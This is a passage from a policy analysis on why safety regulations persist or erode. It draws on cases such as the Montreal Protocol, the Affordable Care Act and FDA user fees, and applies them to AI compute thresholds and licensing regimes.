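Most safety rules fall under entrepreneurial politics. Wilson thought that such a rule usually passes only when an entrepreneur speaks for the unorganised public, often after a scandal or disaster. Ralph Nader did this for car safety in the 1960s. Once a rule has passed, the entrepreneur may move on to another cause, while the companies it regulates keep paying its costs.

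Pierson was wary of classifications like this one. A single policy can have several politically important features, and their effects depend on the parties and institutions around it. A policy can also move between categories. A safety rule that requires outside audits, for instance, gives auditors a concentrated benefit they did not have before.

The theory of feedback implies a further handicap for safety rules, because their benefit is a harm that does not happen. Nobody can identify the people a building code has saved from fires, so those people don't write to their representatives to defend the code. Meanwhile, the costs appear in company accounts every year. If the rule works well, accidents become rare and the rule begins to look unnecessary. An accident brings attention, but usually not for long, and opponents can cite it as proof that the rule has failed.

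This problem is smaller for some safety rules than for others. Surveys in France, Germany and the Netherlands found that people became more supportive of smoking bans after they took effect, perhaps because people in bars could smell the difference. People get no such daily reminder of rules meant to prevent rare disasters, which include many of the AI rules described earlier.

### The Montreal Protocol

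The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a safety rule that overcame these disadvantages. It restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, above all chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Its main benefit, fewer skin cancers, would be spread across many people and arrive over many decades, while the direct costs fell on a few chemical companies and their customers. Industrial countries first agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 governments changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

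DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had opposed regulation for years. In 1986 it came out in support of international limits, and in March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. Substitutes were more expensive, so they would sell widely only if governments restricted CFCs. A company that expected to do well in substitutes could therefore gain from a rule that also bound its competitors. Once producers had built plants for the substitutes, they stood to lose if governments relaxed the rule. The substitutes also reduced the cost of doing without CFCs, which made it easier for governments to tighten the rule. That cost was a quasi-parameter that the treaty helped to lower. But DuPont first changed its position before the treaty existed, in response to the prospect of regulation.

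Countries also needed a reason to join. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett attributes much of the Montreal Protocol's success to its trade restrictions. Members had to stop trading CFCs, and some products containing them, with countries that didn't join.

A simplified example shows how such restrictions can work. Suppose there are ten countries. Joining costs a country 5 units, and each member's restraint is worth 1 to every country, itself included. Without trade restrictions, a country that joins pays 5 and gets 1 back, so it is always better off outside, even though each country would gain 5 if all ten joined. Now suppose that a member and a non-member each lose 1 because they cannot trade. Leaving out the benefit of other countries' restraint, which a country gets either way, its payoffs are:

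| Other countries already in | If it joins | If it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13 | 0 |
| 3 | −10 | −3 |
| 6 | −7 | −6 |
| 7 | −6 | −7 |
| 9 | −4 | −9 |

A country should now join if at least seven others have. Everyone staying out is still an equilibrium, but so is everyone joining, and the problem is now reaching the tipping point. The Protocol's drafters dealt with this by having it take effect only after at least eleven countries, representing two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to cover their additional costs. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

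The ozone problem was easier than most. Barrett reports US government estimates that the treaty would bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in long-run benefits at a cost of about $21 billion. The country would have gained about $1.4 trillion even by acting alone, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. Universal membership didn't guarantee compliance. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and later work traced much of the increase to eastern China. Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments amended the treaty in 2016 to reduce those as well.

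### The Affordable Care Act

The Affordable Care Act, which President Obama signed in March 2010, gave people benefits they could see. It subsidised private health insurance, paid states to extend Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) and stopped insurers from turning away people who were already ill. It also fined most people who went without insurance. Yet support took years to grow. In polls by KFF, a health research organisation, 46% of Americans viewed the Act favourably in April 2010, but only 37% did in July 2014, after its main provisions had taken effect. The figure was 48% in February 2017 and 64% in early 2025.

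In *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, Lawrence Jacobs and Suzanne Mettler interviewed the same people repeatedly to study how the Affordable Care Act affected public opinion. They found that the Act's effects competed with political influences such as partisanship and trust in government. People who received subsidies or gained insurance were more likely to say that the law had improved access to care, but the law's burdens also affected opinion. In 2021, Hobbs and Hopkins found that different parts of the Act had pushed different groups' opinions in opposite directions, and that these effects roughly cancelled out.

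The threat of repeal seems to have helped the Affordable Care Act. Mettler, Jacobs and Zhu argue in *Policy Threat, Partisanship, and the Case of the Affordable Care Act* that a threat makes people notice a policy and triggers loss aversion, which can strengthen feedback even when partisanship is strong. Consistent with this, Sances and Clinton found that approval was higher in states that had expanded Medicaid than in those that had not, but only after the 2016 election made repeal a real possibility.

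By 2017, Republicans had held more than fifty symbolic votes against the Act, as Ragusa and Birkhead recount in *Congress in Reverse*. That year they controlled both chambers of Congress and the White House, but still failed to repeal most of the Act. Jacobs and Weaver's third mechanism requires a workable alternative, and Republicans could not agree on one that didn't take insurance away from twenty million or more people.

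Voters may have mattered less to the Affordable Care Act's survival than the health industry did. Galvin and Thurston cite research attributing the Act's resilience to support from hospitals, other providers and insurers. They also report that support for Donald Trump in 2016 tended to be higher in counties where enrolment under the Act had risen most. Increases in insurance coverage were associated with a rise of up to three percentage points in voter registration and turnout in 2014, but that effect had disappeared by 2016.

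Congress did remove some parts of the Act. In December 2017 it cut the fine for being uninsured to zero, and two years later it repealed taxes on medical devices, insurers and expensive employer health plans, the last of which had never taken effect. These provisions imposed visible costs on identifiable people or companies, and their benefits were indirect. The subsidies and the Medicaid expansion, which patients and hospitals had come to depend on, survived the repeal drive. This is better evidence for feedback theory than the survival of the Act as a whole, because the same Congresses removed some parts and kept others.

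### A tax reform that came undone

The Tax Reform Act of 1986 had support from both parties. It lowered the top rate of US income tax from 50% to 28% and the corporate rate from 46% to 34%, and it made up the lost revenue by closing tax breaks. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Patashnik describes how later Congresses gradually undid it. They raised the top income tax rate to 31% in 1990 and 39.6% in 1993, and they created new tax breaks. By 2005, a presidential panel had counted more than 14,000 changes to the tax code since the reform.

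A simpler tax code gave most people a small benefit but gave no organised group a strong reason to defend it. The congressional committees that had handed out tax breaks kept the power to do so, and the groups that had lost their breaks could ask for them again. Hardly anyone had made an investment that would lose value if the breaks returned.

Patashnik contrasts this with the 1978 deregulation of US airlines, which also had diffuse benefits and organised opponents but lasted. Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that had controlled fares and routes, so opponents no longer had a friendly regulator to lobby. Airlines reorganised their networks around hub airports, and new low-cost carriers entered the market. Both groups would have lost heavily if regulation had returned. Patashnik later set out strategies for preventing backlash, and two of them match this case: removing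 the institutions opponents rely on and dividing the opponents' interests.

The comparison is imperfect because the federal deficit was large in the early 1990s and would have put upward pressure on tax rates even if the reform had built a strong constituency. The return of tax breaks is therefore better evidence of weak feedback than the rise in rates is.

### How often American laws end

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied how long US federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003 lasted. In its first ten years, a programme had a 4% to 5% chance each year of ending or changing substantially, and about a 1% chance of ending, according to an account of the study from the Niskanen Center, a think tank. About 15% of programmes ended within twenty years. An annual risk of 4% to 5% compounds to about 34% to 40% over a decade, so early change is common even though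 termination is rare.

Berry and colleagues found that a programme was in more danger when the partisan make-up of Congress had shifted since the programme was created. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) compiled major repeals over more than 130 years and found that repeals spike under two conditions, neither of which drafters can control: when the majority party is united, and when it has just returned from a long time in the minority, as the Republicans had after the 1994 elections.

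Policy designers may have some control over the coalition that passes a law. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) found that laws made by diverse coalitions were less durable than those made by strong, unified ones. This may not contradict the common advice to seek broad support, because the study counted a law as less durable if Congress amended it, and an amendment can strengthen a law. By that standard, the Montreal Protocol would look unstable because governments tightened it within three years.

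Rules made by US agencies can be easier to repeal than statutes. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can cancel a recent agency rule by a simple majority in each chamber, if the president signs the resolution. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group critical of the law, counted 16 such repeals in the Congress that began in 2025. The repeals took about 82 days on average, while the rules had taken almost four years to make. Members of Congress had targeted 47 rules, of which 22 were mainly about the environment or climate and 17 about consumer protection or finance. Wilson's classification would predict this concentration, since such rules tend to have diffuse benefits and organised opponents. But the parties also disagree strongly about these subjects, and the two explanations can't be separated using the count alone.

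### Survivors and silence

Programmes that last for a decade are less likely to end afterwards. This could be because they gather supporters with age or because fragile programmes end first. Suppose that half of all new programmes have a fixed 8% chance of ending each year and the other half a fixed 1% chance. The average risk starts at 4.5%. Among the programmes still running, it falls to 3.3% after ten years and 2.3% after twenty, although no individual programme's risk has changed. Case studies have a similar problem, because researchers and the public know about Social Security and the interstate highways, but few remember the programmes that ended.

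Galvin and Thurston argue that policies do not often generate their own political support. In 1996, for example, Congress imposed the time limits and work requirements on welfare that most voters had wanted, but voters did not become more willing to spend money on the programme or warmer towards its recipients. Feedback may have been weak because most people neither received welfare nor knew anyone who did.

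Pierson warned in 1993 that examples of policy feedback were easy to find, but that general claims about when and how often it occurs were rare. Some thirty years later, Mettler and colleagues wrote that researchers still had not systematically studied how political conditions affect whether it occurs. Much of the evidence also comes from pensions, health insurance and other benefits in the United States and Europe. The beneficiaries of regulation are usually harder to identify, so findings about pensioners may not apply to safety rules.

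Policy analysts usually compare options by cost and fairness, and perhaps by whether a legislature would pass them. Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, observe that analysts rarely ask whether a policy will build support once it is in force. To assess this for a safety rule, an analyst would have to name the groups expected to gain a stake in it and estimate whether they will do so before the companies that bear the costs have organised against it.

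## Compute thresholds and how their coverage drifts

A compute threshold determines which developers bear the costs of a rule, and therefore who has a reason to organise against it. Training runs get larger every year, so a fixed threshold can cover more developers and gain more opponents. A run of any given size also produces a more capable model each year, so the threshold can lose much of its purpose as more capable models fall below it.

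### The numbers and who can change them

The EU has two compute thresholds. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose, and so subject to basic duties such as documentation, from about 10^23 FLOP, having first proposed 10^22, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The heavier duties for systemic risk start when a model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, according to Article 51 on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Under the same article, the Commission must amend this threshold by delegated act as technology develops. The Commission adopts a delegated act on its own, and the act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the national governments object within a few months.

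California's SB 53 covers models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". In the text archived by AGORA, this total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and the law covers a developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, including publishing their safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. Only the Legislature can change these numbers, but the state's Department of Technology must advise it on whether to do so by 1 January 2027 and every year after.

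New York ended up with nearly the same test as California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The original text combined the 10^26 line with a second test, compute costs above $100 million (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The final version drops the cost test and, according to Morrison Foerster, identifies large developers by California's $500 million revenue figure. The 10^26 line is in the statute, so moving it presumably takes another act of the legislature. But the law also lets a new state office make rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and that office may influence how developers count compute.

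### More developers over the line

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about twice the EU's threshold. At fivefold annual growth, a model released 23 months later would take 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is also Epoch's estimate for xAI's Grok-3, released at that time. This match illustrates the trend but doesn't test it, because Epoch fitted the trend to frontier models like these. Epoch attributes about a third of the increase since 2018 to longer training runs, so growth could slow after 2027 if developers stop lengthening them.

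Crossing the threshold also gets cheaper over time. A dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year, so a training run that cost $30 million in early 2025 would cost about $9 million three years later. That brings the threshold closer to what universities and small companies can afford, although it was meant to exempt them.

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had listed 33 models above 10^25, and it could not rule out another 22. The 33 came from twelve developers, including Saudi Aramco, Huawei and the French company Mistral. Only two of the models with numerical estimates, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, were above 10^26, and Epoch called its estimate for Opus 4 speculative.

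Forecasts from 2025 project steep growth in both counts. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. For 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Its low and high scenarios for 2030 are 61 and 528.

The number of developers matters more for politics than the number of models, because companies lobby. Epoch's list had 2.75 models per developer. At that ratio, the forecast for 2028 would mean between 37 and 111 developers above the EU's threshold. This range is probably too high, because the leading companies keep adding models, but even half the lower figure would be more than the twelve developers in 2025.

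The newcomers have more reason to oppose the rule than the first companies it covered, because the cost of running tests and writing reports doesn't shrink in proportion to a company's size. The maximum fine doesn't either. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it is 3% of turnover or €15 million. Under the Act the higher figure applies, so the maximum is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million.

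The best evidence comes from the EU. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Epoch estimates Mistral's two listed models at 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25, just above the current threshold, so raising it to 10^26 would leave both below it. It is a fairly safe inference that Mistral was among the firms the governments had in mind.

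However, not everyone who wants the threshold raised wants a weaker regime. *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (MLex, 2025) summarises a statement by the outside experts who worked on the risk sections of the EU's code of practice for these models. They also asked for a higher threshold, along with many more staff at the AI Office. A small office that has to watch a hundred models cannot watch any of them closely. Despite this unusual agreement, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update by April 2026. The Commission could have made one without new legislation, so a lack of legal power does not explain the delay.

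### The same capability for less compute

Developers also learn to get the same performance from less computation, but how fast they do so is very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found a two- to sixfold improvement a year. Epoch AI's informal essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The highest serious estimate, about sixtyfold, is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. MIRI, a research institute, favours halting frontier AI development, and a fast rate supports its case for acting soon.

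Suppose that a developer first reaches some dangerous capability with a run of C operations, and that the compute needed for it falls by a factor g each year. The capability drops below a line L after

log(C / L) / log(g) years.

For a capability that first took 10^27 operations, this gives:

| Fall in compute needed | Below 10^26 after | Below 10^25 after |
|---|---|---|
| 2× a year | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
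| 3× a year | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10× a year | 1 year | 2 years |
| 60× a year | 7 months | 13 months |

The slow rates would give legislators time to respond. At the tenfold rate, California's threshold would no longer cover the capability a year after it first appeared. The EU had already spent longer than that considering a new number for its own threshold.

The drift may be slower for small runs than these averages imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 came from two innovations that help more as runs get larger. In one comparison, cited in the Epoch essay, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. But the paper extrapolates from experiments at least five orders of magnitude smaller than the runs of interest, and it leaves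 out gains from better training data, which may account for most of the progress, according to the essay.

Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, giving it much of the large model's ability with less compute. In an early case described in the Epoch essay, DistilBERT kept 97% of the original's capabilities using 3% of its training compute. If frontier models behaved the same way, distilling a model trained with 10^26 operations would take only 3 × 10^24, well under the EU's threshold. The Commission's guidelines partly close this gap by adding the original model's compute to the copy's total, according to Technology's Legal Edge. This rule is easy to apply when one company trains both models, but a company that distils a competitor's model may not know how much compute was used to train it.

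A threshold on training also leaves out the computation a model uses when it runs. "Reasoning" models work through a problem at length before they answer, and working longer improves their answers without further training. Epoch thinks that OpenAI's small reasoning models of 2024 and 2025, such as o3-mini, were probably below 10^25. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that this problem is limited if dangerous performance takes a great deal of computation at run time, because only the owners of large computing clusters can then achieve it, and governments can find those.

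These two drifts require opposite corrections, so a call to "update" the threshold is ambiguous. To keep covering only the largest runs, legislators would have to raise the threshold fivefold a year. To keep covering the same capability, they would have to lower it as fast as efficiency improves. After three years, the two corrected thresholds would differ by a factor of 3,375 if efficiency improves threefold a year, and by a factor of 125,000 if it improves tenfold.

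Existing law mostly favours raising the threshold. California's Department of Technology must advise on keeping the definition of a frontier model at the frontier of development, and the EU's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Both choices have some justification. New dangers are most likely to appear first in the largest models, and California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models behind the frontier may one day need further legislation. But each increase in the threshold shortens the time before a dangerous capability can be reached with less compute than the threshold. In the table, raising it from 10^25 to 10^26 halves that time.

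Most of this drift comes from the outside pressure that Gerschewski describes, not from the threshold itself. The threshold could add to the drift, though, if developers worked harder on efficiency to stay under it. A duty to publish a report would not have much of this effect, because reporting costs little compared with a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars. But a ban on training above a set amount of compute would give every developer a reason to fund the research that weakens it. Barnett considers a regime that combines such a ban with restrictions on efficiency research, because progress would otherwise defeat the ban. He classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

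### Who gains a stake

The covered developers have the most at stake because they bear nearly all of the direct cost, but not all of them resist. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 lists Anthropic among the supporters, alongside civil society, labour and AI safety groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business associations opposed it unless it was amended.

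Small firms below the line are weaker allies of a threshold than is sometimes assumed. The threshold spares them and burdens their larger rivals, but the advantage is slight because disclosure costs a large developer very little relative to its revenue. Many small firms also build their products on the large developers' models, so anything that delays those models hurts them too. Some also expect to grow past the line. A developer whose largest run is 10^24 operations will reach the EU's line in about 17 months if it keeps pace with the frontier.

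All this suggests that exempt firms will defend the exemption but have little reason to defend the duties. The French and German campaign is consistent with this, since both governments asked for a wider exemption on behalf of local firms. The Assembly's summary of SB 53's supporters doesn't mention exempt AI companies as a group, but it is only a summary, and companies that a bill exempts rarely take a position on it. An attempt to repeal the duties would be a better test, since repeal would make the exemption irrelevant. If small developers then lobbied to keep the duties on their rivals, the claim would be wrong.

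Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous capabilities, could be a stronger constituency for these laws, but the laws create little demand for their work. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but doesn't require them to hire any. The final RAISE Act omits the third-party audits in earlier drafts, according to MultiState. Those audits would have given a group of firms a steady income that depended on the law.

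Some officials now have a clearer interest in maintaining oversight. Large AI developers in New York will pay assessments that fund the state's new oversight office, giving it its own source of money as well as the power to make rules. Those companies will want to keep its budget small. The EU's 36-person evaluation unit can draw on 60 outside experts, whom the European Commission recruited to advise on which models to classify as risky and to alert the AI Office to systemic risks. These experts bring knowledge and some prestige, but they add little voting support.

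California's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports required under SB 53. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the office will publish only anonymised totals. This confidentiality has good reasons, such as keeping security weaknesses from attackers, but it also means that the public, the law's main intended beneficiary, will see little of the information the law produces.

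### Executive Order 14110

The oldest of these thresholds, set by Executive Order 14110, is no longer in force. President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023 under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the federal government demand information from companies for national defence. Any company developing, or intending to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Department of Commerce about its training plans, its protection of the model against theft and the results of its safety tests. A lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. All these thresholds were to apply until Commerce set its own, which it could update as needed.

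Commerce began demanding reports in early 2024. That September it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finalized it. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order, which they said hindered innovation. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, along with dozens of Biden's other orders and memoranda, after it had been in force for just under fifteen months. Four weeks later xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10^26.

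The order's main defenders were the administration that wrote it and advocacy groups concerned with AI safety and civil rights. The administration left office on the day of the revocation, and the advocacy groups had no means of stopping it. No large developer is known to have campaigned to keep the reporting rule. Feedback theory would predict this, because few companies were covered, the reports were confidential, and nobody had made an investment that would lose its value if the reporting stopped. But the case is weak evidence for the theory. A new president can revoke an order with a signature, and one who was cancelling his predecessor's orders in bulk might well have revoked a popular rule too.

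Two things outlasted the order. The US AI Safety Institute, which Commerce had set up at about the same time to test models in cooperation with developers, continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both use the order's 10^26 threshold and its phrase "integer or floating-point operations". Federal officials meant the number as a placeholder, but it is now in two state statutes, where it is harder to change.

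### Other triggers

SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to look for a definition that lets developers tell before training whether the law will cover them, is simple to apply, and lets outsiders verify the result. Compute does well on the first two criteria. How well outsiders can verify it depends largely on what information they can access. Epoch AI's estimates of compute from benchmark scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is too imprecise for models near the threshold. A regulator that can inspect a developer's records should do much better.

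A capability test would avoid the downward drift by applying the duties to the models that need them, regardless of training compute. It would also give companies more to dispute, because the result depends on who runs the test and how hard they try to draw out the model's abilities. A developer that would take on duties by finding a dangerous capability has a reason not to look very hard. Nobody can run the test until the model exists. These problems matter more when the test can exempt models above a compute threshold than when it can only add models below it, as the Commission can by designating a model below 10^25. Bertuzzi reports that in 2025 some experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, backed a mechanism for developers to rebut the presumption of risk. That would spare harmless models, but every newly covered developer could file a rebuttal, and the AI Office would have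 to answer each one.

A spending threshold, such as the cost test New York discarded, would gain new opponents more slowly than a compute threshold but lose coverage faster. Frontier training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year, against fivefold for compute, so the largest runs outgrow a fixed sum somewhat more slowly than a fixed amount of compute. But the cost of reaching a given capability falls faster than the compute it requires, because chips also get cheaper. If the compute required falls threefold a year and computing per dollar rises by 49%, that cost falls about 4.5-fold. Developers could also dispute what a run cost, particularly if they design their own chips or get computing from an investor at a discount.

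Another option is to set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Epoch AI projects about 11 notable models in 2030 with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, compared with 235 above a fixed threshold of 10^26. The number of covered developers would stay small without amendments to the law. But a developer could not be sure in advance whether it was covered, because a rival's larger run might raise the threshold. The threshold would also rise fivefold a year, even as dangerous capabilities came to require less compute.

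The last possibility is to regulate the developer as a whole. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in 2025 and suggested spending on AI research and development as the trigger. The duties can then cover everything the company does, including small models, distilled ones and those it never releases. California and New York have partly adopted this approach with their revenue tests. Companies already audit their revenue, and hardly any would give up sales to avoid publishing a safety plan, so revenue is probably the hardest trigger to game. It also softens the upward drift, since a small developer that crosses 10^26 takes on only the lighter duties. But a revenue test misses a company with a great deal of investors' money and nothing to sell yet, which could train one of the largest models in the world without having to publish a plan for managing the risks under SB 53.

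## Licensing and the argument from incumbents' interest

A compute threshold adds duties but does not stop anyone from training a model. A licensing rule can keep a company out of the market altogether, and that may give the companies already inside a reason to defend it. The argument that it does has four steps:

1. A licence keeps rivals out.
2. The companies that hold licences earn more as a result.
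3. They therefore defend the licence against repeal.
4. A regime with such defenders lasts.

The United States has never required a licence to train or release an AI model, so the evidence comes from other industries, China, and US licences for exporting AI chips.

### Capture, bootleggers and Baptists

Most of the argument comes from the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation because they profit from it, whereas many economists had explained it as a remedy for market failures. He thought one of the main things industries want from the state is control over the entry of rivals. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not admitted any new major airline since its creation in 1938. The paper is a founding text of capture theory, which describes how regulators and rules come to serve the interests of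 those they regulate.

Companies rarely win protection by asking for higher profits, so they need allies who can offer a better reason. In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists in the American South campaigned on moral grounds for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, gained from the same laws because their legal competitors had to close. The two groups never had to meet. Yandle later concluded that social regulation lasts when groups of both kinds want it.

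The bootleggers may care a great deal about how the rule works. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler's *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981) describes how the US came to require scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, on new coal power plants, even those burning low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air. Eastern producers of high-sulphur coal wanted to stop power companies from switching to cleaner western coal. The book argues that the rule cost billions of dollars more than necessary.

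### What a licence is worth to its holder

Suppose keeping rivals out is worth 100 a year to a licensed company, and the licence's duties, such as testing and reporting, cost it 60.

| | Value of the barrier | Cost of the duties | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Licence with heavy duties | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Licence with light duties | 100 | 10 | 90 |

The company prefers the heavy licence to none, and would pay up to 40 a year to prevent repeal. But it would pay up to 50 to have the duties cut to 10. The theory therefore predicts that the licence will survive while its duties weaken. Legislators who had counted on the company's support would face its opposition whenever they tried to enforce or update the duties.

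This assumes that the barrier is worth the same however light the duties are. Sometimes the duties are the barrier, because a large company can spread the cost of a testing team over much more revenue than a small one. Suppose that a licence with no duties is worth 40, and that each unit of duty costs the holder 1 but adds *k* to the value of the barrier by discouraging rivals. With duties that cost *D*, the holder's net gain is

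40 + *k*D − D = 40 + (*k* − 1)D.

If *k* is 1, the holder gains 40 whatever the duties cost, and has no reason to weaken them. If *k* is more than 1, it has reason to seek heavier duties, a strategy that the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman called "raising rivals' costs". People who accuse AI companies of seeking capture often fail to distinguish these two mechanisms, although a company protected by a closed list of licences should lobby for lighter duties, while one protected by the cost of compliance should lobby for heavier ones.

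The barrier also loses value to each holder as the authority grants more licences. If it yields 1,000 a year in extra profit and the holders share this equally, 16 holders get 62.5 each, which still covers duties of 60. With a seventeenth, each gets 58.8 and the licence is no longer worth defending. Support would probably fall sooner, because more holders also means more competition, which reduces the total extra profit. So an authority that admits every company able to meet the standard gradually removes the incumbents' reason to support it. In Greif and Laitin's terms, the number of holders is a quasi-parameter, and fair administration raises it, which undermines the regime.

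Some rivals lie beyond the licence's reach. A foreign developer can publish an open-weight model, one whose trained numbers anyone can download and run, without asking an American regulator for permission. If such rivals account for a share *s* of the competition that the licence was meant to exclude, the barrier is worth only 100(1 − *s*):

| Share of competition out of reach | Barrier | Net gain, heavy duties | Net gain, light duties |
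|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 40 | 90 |
| 20% | 80 | 20 | 70 |
| 40% | 60 | 0 | 50 |
| 60% | 40 | −20 | 30 |
| 90% | 10 | −50 | 0 |

Above 40%, the holder would rather have no licence than one with heavy duties, though it would still defend a light one. It could also ask the government to extend the rule to foreign models, for instance by stopping domestic companies from hosting them. Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, has accused Anthropic of wanting something like this. According to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com report, he said that labelling Chinese open models as products of intellectual property theft would scare American developers away from them. He named two American startups, Thinking Machines and Cursor, that had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. The accusation fits the theory, but a company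 could take the same position purely out of concern for security.

### Drug approval and its user fees

American drug approval has been a test of this argument for more than sixty years. A 1938 law required companies to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug, but an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected. Then thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. In 1962 Congress required companies to show that a drug works and to wait for the agency's approval, which made the system a full licensing regime.

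The first two steps of the argument hold up fairly well here. The economist Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1990 that FDA regulation had sharply reduced the research productivity of small American drug companies, while the largest companies lost less and gained sales from weaker competition. Some evidence supports the third step too. When a Texas judge suspended the approval of the abortion drug mifepristone in April 2023, more than 400 pharmaceutical and biotech executives signed an open letter defending the FDA's authority. But they were protecting the value of approvals they already held, and they might not fight as hard for the testing that comes before approval.

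In the early 1990s drug companies often waited more than two years for the FDA to decide on an application, partly because the agency had too few reviewers. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge companies for applications, and in return the agency accepted review deadlines. By fiscal year 2025 an application with clinical data cost about $4.3 million. Fees now pay for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs. The fee law expires every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates new performance goals with the industry. If Congress let the law lapse, the agency would lose much of the money that pays its reviewers. New York's AI oversight office, which large developers will fund, could end up in a similar but milder position.

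The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The effect on safety is harder to establish, because the FDA approves only a few dozen new drugs a year and companies withdraw very few of them. The same report found that the share withdrawn for safety reasons was 3.1% in the eight years before the Act and 3.5% in the eight years after, but within the later period it rose from 1.6% in the first four years to 5.3% in the next four.

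Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to be withdrawn later or to need a serious new warning, which suggests that reviewers were rushing. FDA staff disputed the data, but Carpenter and another group of colleagues found a similar pattern in 2012. Even so, the fees may have done more good than harm. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while at most about 56,000 were lost to drugs later withdrawn.

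The fees' effect on the agency's standards is less clear. Jonathan Darrow and colleagues found in 2020 that 81% of new drugs approved in 1995–1997 had at least two main clinical trials behind them, compared with 53% of those approved in 2015–2017. That looks like the predicted weakening of duties, but patients also wanted faster approval, most visibly the AIDS activists who protested at the FDA's headquarters in 1988. By the later period, more of the drugs were also for rare diseases, for which large trials are difficult. Congress also made the rules stricter in 2007, after Merck had withdrawn the painkiller Vioxx because it raised the risk of heart attacks, by giving the FDA power to demand further studies of drugs already on sale.

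The fees show that an authority can reduce the cost of holding a licence by shortening the wait, without asking for less evidence. In the example above, if faster reviews alone cut the cost of duties from 60 to 40, the holder's net gain would rise from 40 to 60 and the tests could stay the same. Drug regulators have another advantage over AI regulators, because a foreign medicine has to pass through customs before an American pharmacy can sell it, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model from abroad.

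### China's filing requirement

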